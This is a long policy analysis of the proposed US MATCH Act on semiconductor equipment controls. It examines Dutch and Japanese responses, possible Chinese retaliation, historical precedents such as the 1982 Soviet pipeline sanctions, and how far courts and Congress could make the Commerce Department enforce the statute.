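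Japan relies on American forces for its defence and on Chinese minerals for its factories, so it has reasons to avoid a public quarrel with either country. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to critical minerals. The MATCH Act would require Japan to impose the restrictions that China had warned against.

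Relations between China and Japan have worsened since then. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users. Japan may be more willing to side with Washington now that it has already suffered some retaliation, or it may be more anxious to avoid further retaliation. It has not commented on the bill, which is consistent with either possibility.

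### How China could retaliate

After the House committee's April vote, China's Commerce Ministry warned that the American chip bills would "severely disrupt the international economic and trade order" and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. The Next Web noted that the ministry announced no specific retaliation. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest", according to Chow.

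China's best-known leverage is its control of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets in cars, wind turbines and precision machinery. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium. In December 2024 it had also banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are important to electronics. It suspended that ban for a year in November 2025, but exporters still need a licence, so officials can slow shipments without announcing a new policy.

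China's newer means of retaliation are legal measures against companies that obey foreign controls. Order No. 834, which China's State Council published on 7 April 2026, authorises action against companies that harm Chinese supply chains. A separate decree covers foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the decree allows countermeasures that may also apply outside China, and that China had announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. He would not speculate on what China might do to Dutch companies.

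A recent dispute gives some idea of how China might retaliate. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took special powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within days China blocked chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the company's output, and carmakers on several continents soon faced shortages. China began allowing exports again after the Trump–Xi truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

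In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Reiners (2026) argued that China would probably make an example of the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. The Nexperia affair makes that plausible, but it also suggests that China would choose a target other than ASML. Punishing ASML would hurt Chinese fabs, which need its parts and engineers. A shortage of magnets or cheap chips would lead the rest of European industry to put pressure on the Dutch government.

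### What earlier pressure achieved

American pressure has changed Dutch policy several times. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. American officials lobbied against the sale for more than a year and shared intelligence with the Dutch prime minister, according to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020. The licence expired in 2019, and the government did not renew it. The United States had to persuade the Dutch because it could not block the sale itself. The Commerce Department had looked into doing so, Reuters reported, but the machine's American content was below the 25% de minimis threshold.

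The understanding that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached in January 2023 went further. The three governments never published its terms, but the Netherlands then restricted exports of ASML's best immersion scanners and Japan adopted its 23 controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments both said their rules did not single out any country.

The case most like the MATCH Act came in October 2023, when BIS claimed jurisdiction over some older immersion scanners going to advanced fabs if they contained any American parts. The claim would lapse if the exporting country put the machines on its own control list. The move angered Dutch politicians. Three parties, including Jetten and Sjoerdsma's D66, wanted the cabinet to defend ASML more strongly, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*.

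In September 2024, the Dutch government added the machines to its own export-control list, and ASML began applying to The Hague for licences. An American threat had prompted the change, but the Dutch also had a practical reason to make it, since it returned licensing decisions to them. The new rule left officials free to grant licences, whereas the MATCH Act would expect them to refuse in almost every case.

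In 2024 American officials told allies that they might apply the foreign direct product rule to companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron if those companies kept giving China access to advanced tools. Washington then held back from a larger confrontation by exempting the Netherlands and Japan in its December 2024 package. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia, so it was willing to impose the rule on friendly governments with fewer controls and less bargaining power.

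Supporters can read the exemption as the reward for Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and sceptics as evidence that Washington backs down when the important toolmaking countries resist. Both are partly right, because more controls on machines followed the threat, but the exemption still allowed servicing.

Earlier rules also show how quickly the two governments can act.

| Control | Announced | In force | Days |
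|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch controls on the best immersion scanners | 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 177 |
| Japanese controls on 23 types of equipment | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 114 |
| Dutch controls on older immersion scanners | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 1 |
| Dutch controls on more measuring and inspection equipment | 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | 76 |

A government that has already decided to act can meet a 150-day deadline. But these figures leave out the months of bargaining before each announcement, which took most of the time. They also cover licence requirements for goods, which are easier to write than limits on repair work.

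### The Soviet gas pipeline dispute

The most discouraging precedent for the sponsors is from 1982. Western European countries were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to bring them Siberian gas. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan stopped American companies from supplying the project. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence.

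The second group makes the case a close parallel because the United States was claiming control over products that European companies built in Europe to American designs. The European Community protested that this violated international law. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in British trade to order several companies not to comply. France required the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors. West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts.

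In September 1982 the District Court of The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic equipment it had sold for use in the Soviet Union. The company argued that the American ban prevented delivery, but the court found that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale.

Washington barred several of the companies that defied the sanctions from buying American oil and gas technology, but they kept working. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, 148 days after he extended them, citing a new understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied that it had agreed to anything.

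ChinaTalk gives three reasons why the MATCH Act might fare better than Reagan's order. That order came with little consultation, but talks on chipmaking tools have gone on for years. The tool controls mainly threaten particular companies' income, while European leaders considered the gas vital to their energy security. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also already tacitly accepted American jurisdiction when Washington uses it to stop the smuggling of banned tools through other countries.

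The first reason is sound. Dutch politicians reject the second. Sjoerdsma called opposition to the bill a matter of national interest, and the November motion mentioned possible harm to national security. The third is weaker than it might seem, because a government can welcome help in catching smugglers who break its rules and still object when another country changes those rules.

Reagan could end the dispute by withdrawing his own order, whereas a president who wanted to give way under the MATCH Act would have to use some means within the law, such as a generous finding of "the same practical effect".

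### What American parts give Washington

The companies of 1982 could defy the United States because they already had most of the technology they needed, and their contracts were valuable compared with what Washington could take away. ASML is in a much weaker position. China accounts for about a fifth of its sales, and if it disobeyed American rules to protect them, it would risk losing the American parts that the rest of its sales depend on.

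American content may make up a modest share of the value of ASML's machines. In October 2022, then chief executive Peter Wennink said the company's systems contained limited US technology. A small share would not limit American jurisdiction under the bill, which sets the de minimis threshold at zero. Some of the content is also hard to replace. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego, and an ASML factory in Connecticut builds major modules. Exports from both are subject to US law despite their Dutch ownership. ASML also has thousands of employees and large customers in the United States.

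Penalties for not complying could include fines, seized assets and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk. A complete technology cutoff would be hard to carry out because it would damage the American chip industry. Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants all need ASML's EUV machines. Smaller threats are more believable. For example, BIS could license Cymer's parts on condition that ASML did not use them in China, and fine ASML if it did.

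Toolmakers could replace some American parts. Japan's Gigaphoton already makes light sources for immersion scanners. Tokyo Electron could buy more of its power supplies and gas controls from Japanese companies such as Daihen and Horiba. But to escape the bill's presumption about chips, a toolmaker would also need electronics from a factory with no American machines, and hardly anyone outside China is trying to build one.

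Earlier export controls on satellites offer a comparison. In the defence bill for fiscal 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts onto the list of controlled munitions, which made it very difficult to launch them on Chinese rockets. The French company Alcatel Space designed a satellite without the controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2005. American manufacturers complained for years about lost business, and in the defence bill for fiscal 2013 Congress allowed the president to move satellites off the list.

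In that case designing out American parts took about six years, longer than the five years the House texts of the MATCH Act would stay in force. Redesigned tools would therefore do little to undermine this bill. They would matter if companies expected Congress to keep renewing it, or came to see American parts as a lasting risk. American component makers would then bear the loss.

### What EU and Dutch law could do

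Sjoerdsma told parliament that EU law offers various ways to soften the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but he did not name any and would not say which the government might use.

The older one, the Blocking Statute of 1996, forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for damages. The European Commission can add a law to the annex if the European Parliament and the member states do not object. It added the US sanctions on Iran in 2018, after Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement and restored them. Large European companies, including Total and Siemens, still left Iran or stopped taking new business there because they valued their access to the United States more.

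ASML would probably make the same choice. If the EU listed the MATCH Act, ASML could ask the Commission for permission to obey American law, arguing that refusing would seriously damage the company. Without that permission, it would have to break either European or American rules. China might also punish ASML for ending its service contracts.

The other law is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act fits that description closely, since it threatens controls on Dutch exports unless the Netherlands passes controls of its own. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American services or exclusion from public contracts.

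The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have about eight weeks to decide whether coercion exists. Together, these steps can take roughly 177 days, before the EU tries to negotiate or chooses any countermeasures. By then, a 150-day deadline would have passed, but a 240-day one would not.

The votes are also uncertain. The decision needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The six countries that opposed the bill on 30 November, including the Netherlands, have about 45%. Opposing an American bill at a meeting is much easier than voting for a trade fight with the United States. D66, which now leads the Dutch government, helped vote down a Dutch motion in October 2023 to raise the possible use of the instrument in Brussels, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Europese top van 26 en 27 oktober 2023* (2023).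 The party may see the matter differently now.

### Whether the deadline would work

The threat is more likely to change ASML's behavior than to change Dutch law. If BIS extended its controls, the company would almost certainly comply, even if the Dutch government objected. The government would have four broad choices.

| Dutch response | Who would decide on ASML's licences | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
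| Adopt the American controls openly | The Hague | Abandons country-neutral, case-by-case policy and invites Chinese retaliation |
| Keep the present legal framework but refuse nearly all Chinese applications | The Hague | Works only if Washington accepts that the practical effect is the same |
| Refuse to align and let BIS extend its rules | Washington | Gives up control of ASML's exports |
| Forbid ASML to comply with American law | The Hague, on paper | Puts ASML's American parts and other markets at risk |

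No minister appears to have proposed the last option. The third option's one attraction is that the government could tell China it had no choice. The first would please Washington most but would be humiliating after a minister promised parliament that nobody would dictate Dutch policy.

The second is the most likely for sales of machines, because it is close to what the Dutch did with EUV and would keep licensing decisions in The Hague. The confidential certifications in the June version of the bill would help. A quiet arrangement might satisfy both governments but frustrate the bill's sponsors.

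Servicing would be harder. In answers to parliament from the 2024–25 session, published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government said its measures apply to the products companies want to export, not to the companies themselves. It can refuse licences for spare parts, and members of parliament were already asking about this. But the EU's Dual-Use Regulation covers technical help mainly when it supports military uses or weapons of mass destruction, so it would not normally stop an engineer already in Shanghai from recalibrating a scanner in a commercial fab. The EU does ban this kind of technical help under its sanctions on Russia, but a similar measure against China would need the agreement of all 27 governments.

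This legal gap gives some weight to supporters' main reply to the Dutch, which is that years of talks have produced no agreement on servicing. ChinaTalk makes that argument and also doubts that the bill would do lasting damage to alliances that survived Trump's threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO.

The Dutch have not publicly stated a position on servicing. Their objections are about who should decide, and they have not proposed their own date or limits. If they offered to stop supplying parts to the most advanced Chinese fabs, they would weaken the case for a deadline more than another letter to Congress could.

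Reiners suggests that a bargain is possible if European countries follow through on their own plans to reduce their dependence on China. In one possible bargain, the Netherlands would restrict parts and quietly refuse more licences, and the United States would accept that as alignment and help Europe withstand Chinese retaliation. The bill encourages American diplomats to offer incentives but provides no money for them. After the Nexperia affair, a Dutch government might value a guaranteed supply of magnets more than any concession on ASML.

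## Would a statute bind the Commerce Department?

The Dutch cabinet reportedly plans to ask Washington not to apply the restrictions even if they become law. The MATCH Act's supporters assume that an administration would have to apply them. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) argued in April that a statute makes policy last across administrations and "prevents Beijing from treating every summit as a chance to unwind rules". ChinaTalk called the resulting controls "almost immutable". Reiners expected in November that the White House would keep discretion over how aggressively to apply the law, and so could leave its toughest provisions unenforced.

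The two sides are mostly talking about different decisions. An administration could not lawfully repeal a control that the Act required. But it could fail to write the control, grant exceptions or leave violations unpunished, and hardly anyone could sue over it.

### Congress's power and the president's

Presidents can control exports only with power Congress delegates to them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to imports on 20 February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise the president to impose tariffs.

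Presidents also have some powers over foreign affairs that Congress cannot take away. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports, because only the president may decide which foreign governments and territorial claims the United States recognises. But the Court refused to say that the president has sole control of foreign relations. Courts usually follow Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, which put a president's power at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The sale of an etching tool is ordinary foreign commerce, so a constitutional challenge to the MATCH Act's controls would probably fail.

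The bill's instructions on diplomacy are easier to resist, because presidents of both parties have treated orders to negotiate as advice. They often do so in signing statements, which presidents issue when they sign bills. Trump issued one for the last defence bill on 18 December 2025. According to the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), he welcomed the way the law wrote parts of more than a dozen of his executive orders into statute. But he objected to a section on how the administration must present certain budget requests. Trump (2025), in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, said his administration would read that section so that it did not impair his management of the executive branch.

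Three months before the objection, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) had raised "significant policy and constitutional concerns" about the Senate's version. A signing statement cannot change a law, but officials who work for the president will usually follow it. If Trump treated the MATCH Act's diplomatic instructions as advice, the deadline for controls would still apply.

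### Writing rules, granting licences and punishing violations

Publishing a regulation is the easiest duty to check, because BIS will either have published a countrywide control on immersion scanners by the deadline or not. ChinaTalk wrote that the Act would compel the executive to preserve today's controls, but neither the introduced bill nor the committee substitute expressly forbids BIS from repealing them. Both direct officials to publish regulations by a set date and every year afterwards. Foreign companies have no new American rule to obey until BIS publishes those regulations.

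The bill gives these duties to named officials rather than to the president. This would help anyone who wanted to sue, because courts are very reluctant to give orders to a president. The president could still tell the officials what to do and dismiss them if they refused.

It is harder to check whether officials follow a licensing policy. A presumption of denial blocks exports only while officials rarely make exceptions, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe it as "effectively barring" them. When BIS relaxed its policy on H200 chips, it did so publicly, by changing the published standard. The MATCH Act would rule out such a change for covered tools, but BIS could still formally keep the presumption while approving repeated exceptions, in decisions that the law keeps confidential.

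The Commerce Department could more easily avoid restricting servicing, because the committee text does not clearly require officials to refuse licences for it. BIS can meet a licence requirement by issuing one general licence that covers everyone. Within days of adding Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a temporary general licence that let American companies keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones, and it renewed that licence repeatedly until August 2020. A similar licence could let ASML maintain every scanner it has already delivered to China, and servicing would still formally require a licence.

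Punishing violations is a separate matter. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. The Court relied on a provision in the U.S. Code's *Application; definitions* that excludes from review any action "committed to agency discretion by law". Neither House text from April orders BIS to investigate or penalise anyone.

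However, the government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company that shipped a scanner without a licence in 2027 could face a case in 2031 under a different president. One of the smaller bills from the April markup would extend the period to ten years. Because of this risk of later penalties, Reiners warned that lenient enforcement would leave ASML exposed to a more hawkish administration. Companies may also obey a rule that nobody is enforcing for the same reason, provided BIS has written it.

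### What section 1762 closes off

Both April texts exempt the new duties from public comment and judicial review by extending to them an exemption in section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act. That section, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Administrative procedure*, exempts export control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 but keeps some protections for companies facing penalties.

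The exemption is older than the current law. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had nearly the same wording (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the Act was the only major export control statute of its time with such an exemption. Moloney (2025) criticised the exemption's effect on the Entity List, where decisions are often opaque, slow and subject to little judicial review.

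The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions and compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld". Environmental groups and others use the second remedy to enforce deadlines that agencies have missed. Section 1762's exemption takes away both remedies. A plaintiff might argue that the exemption covers only functions "exercised", and that officials who miss a deadline have not exercised one. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

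A plaintiff can still bring a narrower kind of lawsuit, claiming that officials acted ultra vires, or beyond their powers. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little this claim offers plaintiffs. Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2020 over forced labour, an accusation the company disputed. Changji argued that the Export Control Reform Act directs Commerce to list foreign parties for reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and that human rights appear only in a different part of the Act.

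The court accepted that Changji could bring a claim outside the Administrative Procedure Act but found that it was unlikely to win. To win such a claim, a plaintiff must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The error must be "so extreme that one may view it as jurisdictional or nearly so". Commerce probably made no such error, because its reading of a catch-all clause in the Export Control Reform Act was plausible.

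The judges also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security. They took that approach from a ruling earlier that month, in which the D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected FedEx's challenge to how Commerce holds carriers responsible for illegal shipments.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) confirmed the narrow approach in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a dispute over a licence to store spent nuclear fuel. The Court said plaintiffs often dress up an ordinary disagreement about a statute as an ultra vires claim, and compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Farah (2025) reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts thought the decision might limit challenges to illegal executive action more widely.

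Under this test, some provisions of the MATCH Act would be much easier to enforce in court than others. BIS would contradict the words of the statute if it published a rule taking immersion scanners off the countrywide list, as would the secretary by granting a second waiver when the text allows only one. A court could find either violation without weighing any evidence. But a generous finding that Dutch rules have "the same practical effect" as American ones would be almost impossible to challenge, because the text leaves that judgement to officials.

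The committee text's sentence on unilateral controls also matters more in an ultra vires case. The sponsors' reading of it should win in an ordinary case, but here the government would need only a plausible reading, which the wording allows.

The Export Control Reform Act contains a clause that might pass the test: "no fee may be charged" in connection with a licence application. Dong (2026), a lawyer writing in Lawfare, argued in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the 25% payment on H200 sales to China broke this clear command, so a court could hear the case despite section 1762. The Congressional Research Service was less certain. The administration collects the money as an import tariff, and no court seems to have interpreted the ban on fees.

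### Who could sue over a missed deadline

The best way to challenge a missed deadline is probably to seek mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a duty. Section 1762 does not mention the federal mandamus law. But that law covers only a duty "owed to the plaintiff", and a deadline that Congress wrote to protect national security is not obviously owed to Lam Research. Even when the duty is clear, judges can refuse an order or allow more time.

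A plaintiff must also have standing, meaning it must show a concrete injury that the official caused and a court could remedy. Dong listed many companies that might have standing to challenge the H200 licences, including Nvidia's competitors, American buyers of scarce chips and AI companies whose Chinese rivals would get more computing power. Some of those arguments also apply to chipmaking tools.

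| Possible plaintiff | Injury it could claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam or KLA | Tokyo Electron keeps business that American rules deny them | They would be suing the agency that decides on their own licences |
| Micron | CXMT and YMTC expand with foreign tools and push down memory prices | It must trace lower prices to the missing control |
| A trade association | Harm to at least one member | Other members may want the deadline missed |
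| A state | Lost tax revenue | A missed deadline would probably raise toolmakers' taxable profits |
| Members of Congress | Officials ignored a law they passed | The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members generally cannot sue over a loss of legislative power |

The American toolmakers have the most direct claim but little reason to bring it, since winning would block Tokyo Electron's sale without giving them one of their own. The Congressional Research Service saw a similar problem with the H200 payments, which chip companies might not challenge for fear of losing their licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but asked only to see its records.

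ASML would have a much clearer injury if BIS did extend its controls, but under section 1762 it too could not ask a court to strike down the rule merely because BIS had ignored its evidence. The exemption makes the administration's decisions harder to challenge, whether they are strict or lenient.

A plaintiff also could not avoid the exemption by calling the missed deadline unconstitutional. Dong notes that constitutional claims against BIS remain possible, but the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds his powers under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

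### When Commerce declined to certify Japan

The closest parallel to a generous certification of the Netherlands is a dispute over whaling. Two laws from the 1970s required the secretary of commerce to certify any country whose citizens were fishing or whaling in a way that undermined international conservation rules. Under one of the laws, certification automatically cut the country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half.

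After rejecting international whaling limits, Japan agreed with the Reagan administration in 1984 to keep to certain limits and end commercial whaling by 1988. In return, the commerce secretary promised not to certify Japan. Conservation groups sought a writ of mandamus to compel certification, and the trial court sided with them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case. The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. ELR's *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Soc'y* (1986) reports that the Court held that neither statute at issue required the secretary to certify Japan for refusing to follow the quotas.

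The laws had left the secretary to judge whether Japan's conduct reduced the effectiveness of the conservation programme. The phrase "the same practical effect" would leave a similar judgement to the officials who certify allies. A private Dutch promise to refuse most licences could be enough, just as Japan's promise of future restraint was. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988, although it kept killing whales under a scientific exemption.

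The conservation groups in *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Society* at least got their case heard, because they had standing and the Court found that the Administrative Procedure Act gave them a right to sue. Section 1762 would deny that right to a plaintiff under the MATCH Act. Justice Marshall dissented in *Japan Whaling*, regretting that Congress would have to act again before the executive obeyed the law.

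### How presidents applied five earlier laws

The Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of a trade law that took effect in January 1975, denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. A president could waive the ban each year by reporting that the waiver would promote freer emigration. Presidents did so for China every year from 1980 to 2001, even after the Tiananmen Square killings, when many members of Congress wanted the waivers to end. President Bill Clinton found in 1994 that Russia fully complied, but Congress did not lift the amendment for Russia until 2012. The ban was durable where no president used the waiver, but routine waivers made it weak. The MATCH Act's single, short waiver is much more restrictive.

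ChinaTalk cites the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 as a law that took a subject out of negotiations with Beijing. Under the Act, the United States is to provide Taiwan with the arms it needs for adequate self-defence, but the president and Congress judge what those are. Every president since then has sold arms to Taiwan. In 1982, however, the Reagan administration negotiated over the sales with China again and promised to reduce them gradually. In 2011 President Barack Obama offered to upgrade Taiwan's old F-16 fighters instead of selling it new ones, and in 2019 Trump approved 66 new ones under the same law. The Act preserved the policy of selling arms but did not settle which arms to sell. The MATCH Act is far more specific about tools, though "comprehensive" restrictions on covered facilities could prove just as open to interpretation.

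In 2017 Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) by 98 votes to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. Trump signed it but complained of "clearly unconstitutional provisions". The act required sanctions on anyone who made a "significant" purchase from Russia's arms industry. On the day the requirement took effect in January 2018, the State Department announced no sanctions and said the threat alone was deterring sales. The department sanctioned a Chinese military body that September.

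Turkey received a Russian air defence system in July 2019, and the Trump administration imposed sanctions 17 months later, on 14 December 2020. Three days earlier, Congress had finished passing a defence bill that declared the purchase significant and gave the president 30 days to act. India began receiving the same system in 2021, but the Biden administration never sanctioned it. Officials could treat buyers of Russian weapons differently because they decided which purchases were "significant", until Congress made that finding itself for Turkey.

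Another part of CAATSA required the president to give Congress time to object before easing important sanctions on Russia. In December 2018, the Treasury proposed lifting sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal. The House voted 362 to 53 to stop it, but the Senate vote was 57 to 42, three short of the 60 needed to proceed, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 had a larger practical effect. Since June 2022, customs officers have had to presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour, and block it unless the importer proves otherwise with strong evidence. Officials must report any exception to Congress and publish it. They still choose which shipments to inspect and which companies to add to a list of suspected firms. In the first three years they stopped more than 10,000 shipments worth over $3 billion. The ban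 took effect on a fixed date, required no finding about any foreign government, and put the burden of proof on importers with goods waiting at the border. A toolmaker under the MATCH Act would also have to ask permission, but only after BIS had written the rule, and the answer would be secret.

The TikTok law gives supporters of the MATCH Act the most reason to worry. In April 2024 Congress gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. After that date, companies that distributed or hosted the app in the United States would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well under way. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

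On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok divestiture law for 75 days. He extended that order several times, far beyond the single extension the law allowed, and no court stopped him. A joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, about a year late.

Apple and Google nevertheless removed TikTok from their app stores when the ban began, and restored it in February 2025 only after the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. Those letters might not have persuaded them if private companies could also have enforced the law.

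The TikTok ban applied directly to companies, so they faced legal risk from the first day. The MATCH Act's central controls would bind ASML only after BIS issued regulations. An administration that wanted to protect ASML could publish the rules late, without having to promise leniency.

### Reports, hearings, money and new laws

If courts are mostly unavailable, Congress has to enforce the Act itself. The bill helps by requiring regular reports and by making officials certify that allies have aligned, because it is harder for officials to certify something false than to stay silent. But a report can satisfy the wording of a law and still tell Congress very little. CAATSA ordered the Treasury to list rich Russians close to the Kremlin. In January 2018 the Treasury published a list of billionaires that closely matched one in *Forbes* magazine, and put its real analysis in a classified annex.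 The MATCH Act's committee text also allows a classified annex to the first review, and the June version would keep certifications confidential.

Hearings work best when officials want to avoid embarrassment and the chairman wants answers. The Senate Banking Committee's readiness to subpoena Lutnick shows some interest in getting answers. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress usually has to file a lawsuit or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and either can take longer than the time limit in dispute. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not hear from him until June 2021.

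Congress can also withhold money. The defence law that Trump signed in December 2025 held back part of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over video of military strikes on boats, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs annual NDAA defense bill with record military spending*. Neither April version of the MATCH Act has a similar penalty. Cutting BIS's budget would leave fewer people to write and enforce the rules, but withholding money from the Commerce secretary's office would avoid that problem.

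Passing another law is the strongest response and the hardest. The case of Turkey shows that it can work when Congress takes away the discretion officials were using to delay. A future defence bill could, for example, state that Dutch controls did not have the same practical effect as American ones and order BIS to act within 30 days, though the president could veto it.

All these methods depend on politics. A Congress that forced the MATCH Act on a reluctant president might press him to apply it, but a later Congress might lose interest well before the five years are over.

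### The firmest and weakest parts

The table ranks the main provisions of the committee text by how firmly they would bind an administration that disliked them, starting with the firmest.

| Provision | Easiest way around it | What would stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners and SMIC's factories stay on the lists | Openly contradict the statute | An ultra vires suit, if someone has standing |
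| One waiver of no more than 60 days | Miss the deadline without a waiver | Mandamus in theory, Congress in practice |
| Rules on American tools by day 240 | Publish late, or define "comprehensive" narrowly | Mandamus for delay, very little for a narrow definition |
| Presumption of denial for covered tools | Approve many exceptions | Committee leaders who ask for the licensing records |
| Controls on companies from unaligned countries | Certify that the allies have aligned | Reports and hearings |
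| Licences for servicing at covered facilities | Issue a general licence | Reports and hearings |
| Penalties for violations | Bring no cases | Companies' fear of the next administration |

On this ranking, "almost immutable" fairly describes the Act's lists but not its treatment of allied companies. The provisions on those companies bind the department least, yet they would change current controls most, because American toolmakers already face many of the limits. The Act would mainly add restrictions on Dutch and Japanese sales and repairs, and these depend on officials making a finding, publishing a rule and refusing licences.

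Congress could fix much of this in the final text. It could make the controls take effect automatically on the deadline unless officials had certified an ally, just as the ban in the Xinjiang law took effect on a fixed date. It could also forbid general licences for servicing, require BIS to publish the number of exceptions it grants, and let American competitors sue over a missed deadline despite section 1762. None of these changes appears in press accounts of the December compromise.

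## Would the controls slow Chinese chipmaking?

The provisions on Dutch and Japanese sales and repairs would leave officials the most discretion, but they would also do the most harm to Chinese fabs if an administration applied them in full. The harm would depend on what those fabs still need from abroad and how long they could run without it.

### What China buys abroad

China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2025, 0.5% less than in 2024 and more than a third of the world total. That figure comes from SEMI (2026), which adds up monthly sales reports from its own members and those of a Japanese trade association. Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, put China's imports at $51.1 billion, up from $10.7 billion in 2016, according to an NBC News report reposted by the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026). TrendForce (2025) cited Chinese customs data that put 2024 imports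 at $47.1 billion.

These totals measure different things. Customs figures leave out Chinese-made tools and may include machinery for flat-panel displays, which shares a customs heading with chip equipment. The Select Committee's lower figure of $38 billion for 2024 covers only five suppliers. But by every measure, China was still buying heavily after the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Customs data also record where a shipment started, which can hide who made the tool. China's direct imports from the United States were only about $2 billion in 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion and imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion, largely because American toolmakers expanded their factories there. Japan was the largest source in 2024, at $14.3 billion. Between 2020 and 2025, China imported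 more than $42 billion of tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands.

China's dependence varies widely by type of tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales from revenue that companies reported to the research firm TechInsights. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of their share of sales in China, based on the assumptions that they sell almost everything there and that China buys 42% of each type of tool, its share of all tool spending in 2024.

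| Type of tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2019 | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Implied share of Chinese purchases, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 2% | 11% | 26% |
| Physical vapour deposition | 1% | 10% | 24% |
| All deposition | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| Atomic layer deposition, the most precise kind | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 2% |
| Lithography | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

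The estimates are a little below the domestic equipment share of more than 30% reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. The difference may be partly due to timing, since Chinese toolmakers grew quickly in 2025. CSET's data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds for its own use, so they could miss some of what Huawei's network makes.

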